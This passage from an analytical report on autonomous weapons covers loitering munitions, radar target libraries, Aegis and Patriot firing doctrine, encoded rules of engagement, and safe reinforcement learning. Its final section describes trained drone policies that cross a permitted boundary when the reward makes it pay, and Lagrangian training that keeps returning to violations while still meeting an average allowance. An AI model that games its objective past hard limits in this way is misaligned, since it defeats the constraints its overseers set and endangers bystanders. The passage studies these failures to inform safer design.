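| Weapon | How it finds a target | Who picks the individual target | Time in the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Radar signals | Its software | Up to 9 hours |
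| Harop | Camera | The operator | Up to 9 hours |
| Mini Harpy | Radar signals or camera | Its software or the operator | At least 80 minutes |
| HARM | Radar signals | Normally the aircrew | About 4.5 minutes |

The United States developed its own loitering weapon to seek out radars, Northrop's Tacit Rainbow, but cancelled it in 1991 before deploying it. In the 1980s the US Navy had an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile that could search for ships, but retired it in the 1990s. Writing for Just Security, Scharre found it curious that the Harpy had so few counterparts when many countries had built automatic defences for their vehicles. Technical difficulty can't be the whole explanation, since Israel had the Harpy in service by the early 1990s. Cost may be part of it, because a weapon sent out without a known target may find nothing and be lost.

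Taiwan's Chien Hsiang munition closely resembles Israel's Harpy, and Taiwan planned to have 104 of them by 2025. Watts and Bode quote Taiwanese officials as saying that if a target's signal disappears, the Chien Hsiang can loiter for more than 500 km in case the signal returns.

### Where the line falls between homing and hunting

The Harpy and the HARM both home in on radar signals, but Scharre and Horowitz classify them differently. Their definitions, like those in the US directive, depend on whether a person has chosen the specific targets. The crew firing a HARM has decided to attack a particular radar, so the missile is semi-autonomous. A Harpy's users have chosen only an area and some types of radar, which is not a specific target group under the directive.

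Scharre and Horowitz accept that a loitering munition's sensor and software may be no more sophisticated than a homing missile's. They argue that the loitering munition differs because it can search for longer and over a wider area. A HARM launched with no particular radar in mind would probably run out of fuel without finding one, so its users have to know what they are shooting at. This argument has some force, because nobody can change a missile's fuel limit by editing a mission file.

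At 0.2 relevant changes an hour, the earlier calculation of how authorisations go out of date gives a chance of at least one change of about 1.5 per cent during a HARM's flight and 83 per cent during a nine-hour Harpy mission. This is a difference of degree, because a Harpy that had to finish within five minutes would leave about as little time for change as a HARM. Crews can also fire a HARM towards a place where they expect a radar to switch on, hoping that it transmits before the missile arrives. They have then chosen a place and a kind of target, much as a Harpy's users do.

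Other writers define autonomous weapons differently. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, argued in *The Killer Robots Are Here* that armed forces already had them. Mark Gubrud, a physicist who supports a ban, has objected to calling missiles semi-autonomous if they find their own targets after launch. Scharre and Horowitz reply that if having a seeker counts as selecting a target, the debate is "a lot of fuss for nothing", because autonomous weapons have existed for almost three-quarters of a century.

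That reply shows that a broad definition would include many old weapons, but not that the definition is wrong. The German homing torpedo of the Second World War, which Scharre and Horowitz use as an early example, steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. The crew that fired it had a particular ship in mind, but the torpedo could not distinguish that ship from another nearby.

The number of autonomous weapons depends on what counts as one. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz wrote that such weapons generally did not exist, and treated the Harpy and the supervised defences of at least 30 countries as exceptions. Horowitz later said in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s.

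Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, want states to control how long and over how large an area loitering munitions and similar sensor-based weapons may operate. Such controls suit the problem better than a single dividing line because the risk grows gradually with both time and area. They also point out that it is unclear whether any military has fielded the Harpy in an autonomous mode, although people often call it an autonomous weapon.

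The label still has practical consequences in the United States. In June 2026 the American company Palladyne AI agreed to make IAI's loitering munitions and market them to the US military (Singsit, 2026, *Palladyne AI gains US rights to IAI’s HARPY, HAROP, Mini HARPY systems*). Under the 2023 directive, an American Harpy would need senior approval or a waiver, since it fits none of the exemptions. The Mini Harpy would too, because the Department of Defense requires the same review for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. The Harop would probably be exempt if an operator always chose its target.

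### Are radars a safe class of target?

Radars have advantages as a target class. Delivery vans and tractors emit nothing like the signal of a missile-guidance radar, so the 2,000 civilian vehicles in the busy box described earlier would produce few or no false alarms. Darkness and camouflage paint do not affect a receiver. A radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles is also military by nature, as the ICRC wants targets of autonomous weapons to be.

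A weapon that matches signals against a library of radar types can identify the type of radar but not who owns it. Russia and Ukraine, for example, both use S-300 air-defence systems. The problem gets worse if the enemy transmits less often. Suppose each side has five radars of the same type in an area, and the enemy switches its radars on for a tenth of the time while the friendly ones transmit constantly. At a random moment, an average of 0.5 enemy radars and five friendly ones are transmitting, so 91 per cent of the matching signals come from friendly radars. Because the library cannot correct this, commanders have to send the weapon to an area where their own side has no radars of that type, and keep those radars out until it has finished.

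Some civilian radars are also a concern. Defense Update reports that the Harpy NG's receiver covers a wider range of frequencies because modern air-defence radars have moved to lower ones. Many airport and weather radars also use fairly low frequencies, so the library may have to separate them from military radars by finer details, such as pulse patterns. Some long-range radars serve both air forces and civil air-traffic control, and measuring the signal would not settle whether attacking one is lawful.

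The signal also doesn't show what is near the radar. Armies often place air defences near the cities, power stations and bridges they protect, so people may live or work close by. The warhead is small compared with most bombs, but its 15 kg charge can still kill people in the street. Planners can check the surroundings of a known radar, but the Harpy's main attraction is that it can find unknown ones, including mobile radars that may have parked beside a block of flats an hour earlier.

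Decoys exploit the same weakness. A transmitter that copies a radar's signal could attract a Harpy and use it up, just as a dummy tank could use up one of the drone's two attacks. The Harpy would have found a listed signal inside the permitted area and hit its source, as its users had programmed it to.

Whoever controls the library can easily widen the class of targets. Adding general surveillance radars to a list of missile-guidance radars would give a Harpy more targets and more chances of hitting something that civilians depend on.

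### The Patriot radar near Najaf

People can also choose the wrong radar. On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the radar of an American Patriot air-defence battery locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired a HARM, which damaged the radar. US Central Command said there were no American casualties and that it was investigating how to change procedures, according to Fox News.

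The pilot had reason to be nervous, because a Patriot had shot down a British Tornado a day earlier and killed both crew members. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* cites the air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth, who reported that several aircrews had to manoeuvre hard and radio for help to make a Patriot break its lock. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, thought the pilot "did the right thing". He told the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot might have thought the radar was Iraqi.

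StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds, without giving a source, that the battery's crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If this is true, their absence may have saved their lives, but it also left nobody at the controls when the radar locked on to a friendly jet.

The HARM worked as intended and hit the radar that the pilot had chosen. It was a semi-autonomous weapon under the US definitions, and it struck a friendly radar even though a person had selected the target. A Harpy whose library listed only Iraqi radar types might have ignored the Patriot's signal, so checking signals against a library could have worked better than relying on a pilot with seconds to react. The library would not have helped if both armies had used the same radar. The case is also a poor test of the Harpy because the F-16's pilot was responding to an immediate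 threat, not searching an area for targets.

### What is known from combat

In its brochures for the Harpy and the Harop, IAI claims "remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat" for both weapons but names no battle. In the Harpy brochure, it also claims over 40 years of operational experience, which would have begun around 1985. According to Defense Update, the first Harpy entered service in the early 1990s. IAI may be counting its experience with other drones.

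Watts and Bode's catalogue records combat use of the Harop but none of the Harpy. The first combat use may have been in 2016, when Azerbaijan reportedly used the Harop against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh, a region both sides claimed. An Armenian defence ministry spokesman said a Harop had hit a bus carrying military volunteers and killed seven of them. In the 2020 war, Azerbaijan used Harops to destroy air-defence systems. Hikmet Hajiyev, an adviser to Azerbaijan's president, called them very effective, but his government had bought them and was fighting the war.

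India and Pakistan gave conflicting accounts of their fighting in May 2025. On 8 May India's defence ministry said its forces had attacked air-defence radars at several places in Pakistan and that an air-defence system at Lahore had been put out of action. It did not name the weapon, though some Indian news reports credited Harpys. Pakistan's military said it had shot down 25 Harops and that another drone had wounded four soldiers near Lahore. Both governments had reasons to exaggerate, and no one could tell from a wrecked Harop whether it had missed, hit its target or been shot down.

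These cases suggest that loitering munitions can destroy air defences, but they are weak evidence about whether limits set in advance hold. In a Harop attack, an operator normally chooses the target on a screen, so a correct hit may be due more to the operator than to any preset area or target class. Judging the Harpy's limits would require knowing how many radars it attacked on its own, how many of those were hostile and how many were inside the permitted area. None of the official claims from these wars includes these figures.

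## Rules of engagement written as firing conditions

Most of the remaining firing conditions, the F in the firing rule, come from the rules of engagement. As with a target class, someone has to turn these rules into tests on sensor data before a weapon can apply them. Navies and armies did this for air defence decades ago.

### Aegis doctrine statements

Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, connects their radar to their missile launchers. According to a Department of Defense account, it compresses the steps from detecting a threat to firing on it into seconds. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, explains how a crew can set firing rules beforehand by entering "doctrine statements" at a console. Each statement is an if-then rule about a track, an object the radar is following. The conditions can include the track's range, bearing, altitude, course and speed,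 how close it will pass to the ship, and its response to an identification signal. The ship sends this signal as a coded radio query, and a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply with the right code.

The crew also chooses what happens when a track matches the conditions. Aegis can alert an operator, recommend firing and wait for approval, or fire by itself. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for ships' manuals, describes entering doctrine by hand to select and adjust the combat system's automated reactions.

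Crews write the statements before a deployment, using what they know about the missiles and aircraft they are likely to meet. They should revise the statements when the ship moves to another region, because a statement written for one coast may match harmless traffic off another.

The most permissive Aegis setting is called "auto-special". Defense News' *The Drift, NavyCon Edition* (2020), which warns that it is simplifying, explains that Aegis then shoots down everything it has identified as a threat until the ship runs out of missiles. Crews want full human control in nearly all other circumstances.

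The US Navy normally requires a person's approval before Aegis fires. It enforces this partly through the doctrine statements and partly through the Fire Inhibit Switch, a key-operated switch that disables the missile launchers. While the launchers are disabled, a badly written statement cannot cause a launch.

Operators gave Montgomery two reasons for this caution. They thought the decision to kill belonged to the ship's captain, and they did not trust Aegis enough to let it fire alone. Radar can show objects that do not exist, especially near a coast, and many operators did not understand how the doctrine statements interact. Ten statements form 45 pairs that might conflict. For example, if one statement orders fire on low, fast, approaching tracks and another forbids fire into a civil air corridor, a missile flying down the corridor matches both, and the crew has to know which statement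 takes priority.

Montgomery, a US Navy commander, thinks the caution could get a ship sunk. *Trust in the Machine* opens with a fictional destroyer near a Chinese-held reef. Its crew has turned the switch off and gets less than five seconds' warning of missiles flying at three times the speed of sound.

The scene is invented, but the time pressure is real. In *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense*, Calfee and Rowe (2004) modelled an Aegis team after interviewing five experienced specialists. In their simulation, a cautious decision-maker takes anything up to 30 seconds and an aggressive one up to ten. A missile at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre a second, so one detected at 25 km arrives in 25 seconds. If the ship's own missile needs ten seconds to launch and intercept, the officer has 15 seconds to decide. The cautious officer takes too long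 half the time, and the aggressive one never does. This is a good argument for automatic fire during a missile attack, but a weaker one in peacetime, when, as Montgomery acknowledges, China could mistake an accidental launch for an attack.

### Phalanx and Patriot

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that is a ship's last defence against missiles. ARI lists it with Aegis and Patriot among the systems that can select and engage targets without a person under defined conditions. Its conditions mostly concern motion: whether an object is approaching, how fast, and whether its path could hit the ship. A missile at 300 metres a second crosses the last 1.5 km, roughly the gun's effective range, in five seconds. ARI's proposed five-second minimum for human decisions would use up all of that time, which explains why the proposal exempts time-critical defence. The gun's short range also physically limits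 the area in which it can engage targets, much as fuel does for a HARM.

According to a 1987 U.S. Army manual, Patriot missile crews can set identification to automatic or manual and, separately, engagement to automatic or semi-automatic. When both are set to automatic, the same software labels a track as hostile and fires on it.

In semi-automatic mode, a person must approve each engagement. In automatic mode, according to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, a battery may fire at any active threat as soon as its operator brings it to "ready". An operator who has forgotten the mode may think this only prepares the battery, when it is in effect an order to fire. Fatal mistakes by people working with such systems include the USS Vincennes's destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988 and Patriot's friendly-fire deaths in 2003. *Machine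 Failing* (2024) links both to flaws in how militaries buy and develop software.

The air traffic near a battery matters as much as the battery's mode. Montgomery cites figures from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, showing that Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles in the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. A firing rule that wrongly matched one sortie in 10,000 would have identified about four friendly aircraft as targets. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

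The Army and the Navy set different rules for similar weapons. Montgomery explains that Army doctrine let junior crews supervise Patriot while it worked automatically, because Patriot defended a small area against a known threat. The Navy required a person to approve Aegis launches because a ship meets many kinds of traffic in many places, and one mistaken launch could start an international crisis.

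### One rule and two tracks

Suppose a ship's crew enters this invented statement:

IF (range < 40 km) and (closest approach < 2 km) and (speed > 200 m/s) and (altitude < 1,000 m) and (no valid identification reply) THEN FIRE

Unlike the drone's firing rule, which only permitted an attack when its conditions were true, this statement orders one, so a missile launches when a track matches unless somebody stops it. The table applies the statement to two tracks.

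| Condition | Anti-ship missile | Airliner with a failed transponder |
|---|---|---|
| Range under 40 km | 25 km: yes | 30 km: yes |
| Closest approach under 2 km | 0.2 km: yes | 1 km: yes |
| Speed over 200 m/s | 300 m/s: yes | 250 m/s: yes |
| Altitude under 1,000 m | 10 m: yes | 10,500 m: no |
| No valid identification reply | No reply: yes | No reply: yes |
| Result | Ship fires | Ship holds fire |

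Only the altitude condition prevents the weapon from firing on the airliner. Airliners normally fly that low only near airports, where they travel slower than 200 metres a second, so requiring a target to be both low and fast excludes nearly all of them.

Suppose intelligence officers warn the crew about missiles that dive from high altitude. If the crew deletes the altitude condition to catch them, the airliner meets the other four conditions and the ship fires on it. A safer change is to add a second statement for tracks above 1,000 metres that requires a speed of more than 400 metres a second, which airliners do not reach. Neither version protects a friendly fighter that returns low and fast with a broken transponder, because the fighter meets every condition in the original statement.

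A silent transponder is weak evidence of hostility. If 500 airliners a day pass the ship and one in a thousand has a faulty transponder, the crew will meet about 180 silent airliners a year and, in peacetime, probably no missiles. The crew could therefore also require that the aircraft has ignored a radio warning before firing. Users of Calfee and Rowe's simulation can, for example, set a query at 30 nautical miles and a warning at 20. An airliner at 250 metres a second would then have about two and a half minutes to answer the warning or turn away. A crew facing a supersonic missile cannot wait that long, so the extra condition suits high, slower tracks better than low, fast ones.

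### Free, tight and hold

Air-defence commanders also control fire with three standing orders. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. U.S. Air Force doctrine treats the right of self-defence as inherent in all rules of engagement and weapon control procedures, but adds that it may not extend to defending others.

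The orders "free" and "tight" differ in whether crews may fire on unknown tracks. An airliner with a failed transponder is unknown, so crews may fire on it under "free" but not under "tight". That protection is less reliable in a fully automatic system. If the software labels a track hostile whenever it matches a set of written criteria, badly written criteria will turn an unknown aircraft into a permitted target.

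The default also depends on what the weapon is for. The hypothetical drone loses little by ignoring a vehicle it can't clearly identify, because it can keep searching. If a ship ignores a possible missile, its crew may die. This is a reason to accept looser rules for defensive weapons than for weapons that search for targets, and Directive 3000.09's exemption for supervised defensive systems is consistent with that reasoning.

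### Which rules a machine can apply

ROE differ in how much interpretation they need.

| What the rule requires | Examples | What the machine would use |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Permitted area, speed, no-strike list | A sensor reading and a stored number or list |
| Estimate | Target class, people nearby, likely blast damage | A model with an error rate and a threshold |
| Judgment | Hostile intent, proportionality, surrender | A substitute that someone chose beforehand |

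Even a firing rule based on measurements depends on the stored data. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners mistook it for a Yugoslav military building. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* notes that the attack should have involved fairly low uncertainty, because the intended target was fixed and known. A machine checking coordinates against the planners' list would also have hit the embassy.

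Measurable signs can sometimes stand in for hostile intent. A crew may treat an approaching aircraft as about to fire if its radar stops searching and starts tracking a single target. Calfee and Rowe cite research in which naval officers classified contacts by comparing them with mental templates built from 22 factors, including radar emissions, flight profile and point of origin. Software can measure many of these factors. But a pilot may lock on to a ship only to threaten or bluff, and the sensor reading would be the same as if the pilot meant to fire.

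Proportionality is harder to write as a firing condition. The law forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Software can estimate how many people a blast might kill, but no sensor can measure how many deaths destroying a convoy would justify. The rule on surrender is simple, but a machine may not recognise the act, as with the soldier putting down a rifle.

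Many real rules mix these categories. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) sets out ten ROE for a language model that directs robots at a military checkpoint. To enforce the ban on pursuing people beyond the perimeter without authorisation, software needs only a position and a yes-or-no record of permission. Another rule keeps robots out of restricted zones "unless a verified threat is present". Software can easily keep robots out of the zones, but a person or a system has to judge whether the exception applies.

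Engineers could turn the mixed rule into a hard limit by dropping the exception, but the weapons would then leave some real threats alone. The checkpoint rules partly do this. The robots should only monitor a person whose intent is ambiguous, and should only observe and report if they suspect that non-combatants are present. An enemy who knew these rules could protect fighters by keeping civilians close to them.

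An Aegis crew can work out exactly when "speed > 200 m/s" is true, whereas the checkpoint system relies on a language model to interpret "hostile intent". A second language model checks the first one's decisions, but both may misread the same scene. Writing the rule in plain English makes it easier for a lawyer to review, but makes its effect harder for an engineer to predict.

### Arkin's ethical governor

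The roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech proposed the best-known design for making an armed robot obey encoded rules. They called it an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine within a safe speed. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. In simplified form, its rule is:

PERMIT ⇒ (λ ≥ τ) and (no prohibition applies) and (at least one obligation applies) and (D ≤ D*)

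λ is the robot's certainty that it has identified the target correctly, and τ is the minimum certainty for the mission. Prohibitions come from the law of war and the ROE, while obligations are orders to attack certain targets, such as enemy convoys. D is the expected harm to bystanders and their property, and D* is the most that the mission allows. If any term is false, the governor blocks the attack. The robot therefore cannot attack something merely because nobody thought to forbid it.

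The governor also searches for a less harmful way to attack. It tries different weapons and release points, rejects any that would break a prohibition, and picks the option with the least expected damage. D* rises with military necessity, which is rated from one to five. The governor accepts only low collateral damage at level two, but accepts high damage at level five.

Arkin's team tested a prototype on a simulated armed drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy troops at a funeral in a cemetery, in an area where it had permission to attack. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. The governor had no rule about funerals, so the prohibition would not have covered the same ceremony in an unmarked field.

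In another scenario, the drone found a convoy near a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor chose a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It allowed this because the convoy had a necessity level of two and the expected harm was low. A commander who rated the convoy at five could have accepted much more harm. Changing the stored law-of-war rules requires two separate permissions, but a commander who can change the necessity level can raise the limit on harm without changing those rules.

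These tests show that a program can apply such rules consistently to the facts it receives. They provide little evidence about whether those facts would be correct, because the designers assumed that robots would eventually identify targets accurately and used hypothetical figures for the weapons. The program has a step for targets who have surrendered, but the demonstrations did not test how a drone would recognise surrender.

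### Who holds the keys

Later proposals pay more attention to who writes and approves the rules. Work presented at the Naval Postgraduate School in 2020 argued that navies should give robots only mission orders that legally responsible people can understand and robots can reliably carry out. This excludes rules that only an engineer can read and instructions too vague to program. An earlier thesis from the school, *Rules of engagement policies automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System*, argued instead that missile defence is so fast that computers must do all the checking against the rules of engagement, leaving people only the power to override the computers.

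*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes turning rules of engagement, targeting directives and the commander's intent into legal clauses that a machine runs and a legal officer reviews. For selected kinds of engagement, each designated officer would have a separately administered check, and every check would have to allow the use of force. An intruder who took over one check could block attacks but not authorise them. The proposal leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

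Separate checks reduce the risk from tampering, but they also stop more legitimate attacks. If each of three checks wrongly blocked 5 per cent of legitimate attacks, and the errors were independent, the system would block about 14 per cent. The checks also don't help if all three rely on the same false radar track. The commander's intent is the hardest part to write as a firing condition. Officers state their intent partly so that subordinates can depart from detailed orders when the situation changes, but a clause fixed before launch covers only the changes the commander foresaw.

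### Objections to encoded rules

According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), critics mainly object that computers lack the human-level judgment needed to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Some also consider these weapons too unpredictable to meet the legal requirement to take precautions. The ethical governor does not answer the objection about judgment, because it relies on a person or another system to supply the facts. It could reduce unpredictability, because engineers can inspect the rules that block an attack even if they cannot fully explain the software that proposed it.

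Another objection applies even if machines identify targets as well as people do. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, argues that the law of war developed around human abilities and limits. Words such as "excessive" can be applied because courts and commanders can ask what a reasonable person would have done. A program can use a number instead, but then whoever chose the number has made the judgment, perhaps months earlier and without knowing the target.

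Arkin has suggested that robots might behave better than soldiers because they feel no fear or anger. *Crimes of Dispassion* warns instead that dispassionate, systematic killing may lead to more violence. Encoded rules cannot settle that dispute, because the governor can block a particular attack but does not limit how many lawful attacks a military launches once they become easy.

### The sea, the street and tired soldiers

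Ray Ramos, a former Ranger officer whose platoon fired on the wrong location in Afghanistan, thinks how well such rules can work depends on the setting. Ramos describes the sky as structured and predictable, and a street in a war as neither. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. A figure in a window might be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot. Ramos thinks more data would not solve this, because soldiers read intent from context while a computer only compares patterns.

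The contrast fits the way armed forces already use automatic fire. An anti-ship missile differs from an airliner in speed and altitude, which radar measures well, but no similar measurement distinguishes a child who is playing from one planting a bomb. The open sea and high altitude are easier only if civil traffic is thin or behaves normally, and deleting one condition from the invented statement would have allowed a weapon to destroy an airliner.

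*Lethal Autonomous Weapons* bases the limit on uncertainty instead of terrain, and would keep autonomous weapons out of highly uncertain engagements for now. This is more precise, because it would allow an attack on a known, isolated bunker on land and rule out one on an unidentified aircraft at sea.

The main reply is that people misjudge uncertain scenes too. Ramos gave the order to fire 20 hours into a 27-hour battle, with air support, working radios and highly trained soldiers. CNA (2018), a US research organisation, found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. According to *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an investigation found 130 human errors in the 1994 accident in which US fighters shot down two US helicopters over Iraq.

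These cases show that a person's approval does not guarantee a correct decision, but not that a machine would do better. CNA's figure is the share of casualties that came from misidentification, not the rate at which soldiers misidentify people, so it is not comparable to a classifier's error rate. Human mistakes also tend to vary, while identical weapons may all repeat the same one. CNAS makes this point about Patriot, whose crews could stop firing once they realised something was wrong, while a fully autonomous version might have continued.

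Ramos accepts that software that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in Afghanistan, and objects only to letting it make the decision. A simple rule based on measured distance might also have helped, since the shots wounded two Rangers. If every Ranger had carried a working locator, a program could have warned the platoon that its own soldiers were near the target, without judging anyone's intent. The program would have needed accurate positions in steep mountains and a way for soldiers to override it when the enemy really was that close.

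## Whether trained policies keep to hard limits

Aegis doctrine statements and Arkin's governor are handwritten rules, so an engineer can read them and work out what they allow. Many newer robots and drones instead use a trained policy, a controller that learned from data or simulation which action to take in each situation. A hard limit is a constraint that a controller must never break, whatever it could gain. The edge of the permitted area is meant to be a hard limit, but it is far from clear that training can produce a controller that never crosses it.

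Engineers often train such controllers by reinforcement learning. The policy starts by acting almost at random in a simulator. After each action, the simulator returns the new situation and a reward, a number designed to be high when things go well. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely, and repeats this over millions of steps. The designers specify only what earns reward, not how to fly or search, so the simplest way to teach the policy a limit is to subtract reward when it breaks the limit.

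### A penalty is a price

Suppose the drone's designers give it 100 points for destroying an armoured vehicle and deduct 50 if it leaves the box. A vehicle is parked just outside, and crossing the edge would raise the drone's chance of destroying it from 0.2 to 0.8. Crossing would gain the drone 60 points on average and lose it 50, so training will make it more likely to cross. The drone would be following the scoring its designers chose, without any malfunction.

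A penalty of 70 would prevent this crossing, but it would not prevent one that raised the chance of success by 0.8. Since the drone may attack only twice, it can earn at most 200 points, so any penalty above 200 outweighs the gain from a path that is sure to cross the edge. But a drone with poor navigation is rarely certain where the edge is. If a path has a 5 per cent chance of leading outside, a penalty of 1,000 takes away only 50 points on average, and a path that earns 60 still leaves the drone 10 points ahead.

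Heavier penalties can also stop a policy from learning its task. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward by running in a wide circle and incurred costs whenever it left a safe region, which was narrower than the circle and had no wall at its boundary. The robot incurred massive costs with a penalty weight of 1, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add that designers cannot work out the right weight from a safety requirement before training.

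### Limiting the average cost

Researchers therefore usually keep the limit separate from the reward. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a task in which each action leads, with some probability, to a new situation, a reward and a cost. The aim is to find the policy that solves this problem:

maximise E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, cₜ is the cost, E is the average over many missions, and d is the allowance. For an area limit, the cost could be 1 for a mission if the drone leaves the box and 0 if it doesn't.

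With an allowance of 0.01, a policy that leaves the box in ten of every 1,000 missions satisfies the constraint. Over 100 missions, it has a 63 per cent chance of leaving the box at least once. That may be acceptable for a warehouse robot that sometimes brushes against a shelf, but people usually mean something stricter by a limit on where a weapon may attack.

The average also doesn't show how violations are distributed. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) defines the standard problem as a limit on the mean cost alone. If the cost counts seconds outside the box and the allowance is 25, a drone that spends 25 seconds outside on every mission passes, and so does one that spends 250 seconds outside on one mission in ten and none on the other nine. The second drone could fly more than six kilometres beyond the edge. Ray and colleagues mention stricter versions, such as a cap on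 the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold, but most experiments limit the mean.

Many versions, including that of Achiam and colleagues, also discount later violations. At a discount of 1 per cent a step, a violation 500 steps into a mission counts less than a hundredth as much as one at the start. The constraint is then weakest late in the mission, when a drone that has lost its satellite signal is least sure of its position.

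### How the Lagrangian method sets the penalty

The commonest way to solve the constrained problem is the Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty during training. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes how the penalty weight, λ, changes with the violations that occur. In its simplest form, the algorithm trains the policy to maximise reward minus λ times cost, measures the average cost C, and then updates the weight:

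new λ = λ + α(C − d), but never below zero

The penalty weight rises when violations exceed the allowance and falls when they drop below it. The number α sets how fast the weight changes.

Suppose a tempting vehicle sits just outside the box in 5 per cent of missions, each crossing is worth 60 points, the allowance is 0.01 and α is 1,000. While λ is below 60, the drone crosses whenever it can, so C is 0.05 and λ rises by 40 a round. Starting from zero, λ reaches 80 after two rounds, and the crossings stop. C is then zero, so λ falls by 10 a round. When λ reaches 50, the drone crosses again, and that round of violations lifts λ to 90. From then on, the drone crosses in one round out of every five, so its average violation rate is exactly 0.01, which meets the allowance even though the drone keeps going back to breaking the limit.

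Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Safety-Gymnasium* that Lagrangian methods tended to swing between strongly safe and strongly unsafe behaviour during training. Engineers who stop training at an arbitrary moment could therefore deploy either a policy that keeps to the limit or one that breaks it.

Setting the allowance to zero would forbid every violation, because costs are never negative and can average zero only if no violation occurs. But λ can then only rise, which pushes the policy towards doing nothing. The algorithm also has to estimate the average from a finite number of runs, which, like the 300 clean trials discussed earlier, cannot rule out rare violations. Ray and colleagues also note that standard methods must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

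Achiam and colleagues designed their own method, CPO, to keep the policy close to the limit throughout training by recalculating the penalty at every update. They proved that the expected cost after an update is at most

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the permitted size of the update, γ is the discount factor, and ε measures how much the new policy could change the expected cost in any one situation. If δ is 0.01, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.1, the cost may exceed d by 140. Yet if each step can cost at most 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so with these values the guarantee rules nothing out. In practice CPO did much better than its guarantee. In the simpler tasks it held the cost almost exactly at the limit, which also means that the policy used up nearly all of its allowance.

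### Violation rates in simulated robots

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a shared set of tests in which simulated robots move to goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Ray and colleagues trained policies on 18 of these tasks, allowing 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000 steps. At the same rate, the hypothetical drone could spend 45 seconds of a half-hour mission outside its box, enough time to fly 1.25 km at 100 km/h.

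The table gives average results, scaled so that a policy trained using PPO without a constraint scores 1 on both measures. PPO and TRPO are standard training algorithms.

| Training method | Reward | Cost above the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of the excess cost but lost between two-thirds and three-quarters of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward but removed less than half of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues, one of whom had led the work on CPO, acknowledged that this contradicted the earlier results. The trade-off was harshest for a four-legged robot, which earned 0 and 5 per cent of the unconstrained reward under the two Lagrangian methods, and a robot that achieves so little can easily stay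 within its limits.

Ji and colleagues later tested eight constrained methods on more tasks. Five of these tasks had an area limit, and in them a robot earned reward by following a circle that ran partly outside a permitted zone. In the published figures, 32 of the 40 combinations of method and robot ended above the allowance. On a task with a simulated car, seven of the eight methods ended at 1.04 to 3.13 times the allowance. The constraint still made a large difference, because policies trained without one ended at 8 to 33 times the allowance.

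Speed limits worked much better, with 44 of 48 combinations ending within the allowance. Ji and colleagues observed steadier results in the speed tasks than in navigation tasks, which involve more randomness. A commander might therefore trust a trained policy to keep to a maximum speed sooner than to stay within a boundary, although four combinations still exceeded the speed allowance.

Newer work still does not show that trained policies keep to hard limits. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested seven methods on eight tasks, with 500 million steps of training each. They still called a policy safe if its average cost stayed below 25, and no method was best across the tasks. They concluded that learning safe policies from camera images "remains largely unsolved". This matters for a weapon like the hypothetical drone, which has to use a camera to find both its targets and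 any people near them.

Other recent tests use robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) counts how often such a robot completes its task unsafely. Extra training on examples labelled for safety raised one model's safety rate from 85.0 to 90.8 per cent, which still left about one run in eleven unsafe. In *MANIGUARD* (2026), robots were given written limits, such as keeping a jar on the table until its lid is closed. When the weakest policies broke a limit, they typically did so almost as soon as they touched the object. In one family of tasks, which involved clutter, no policy broke a limit.

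### Conditions unlike training

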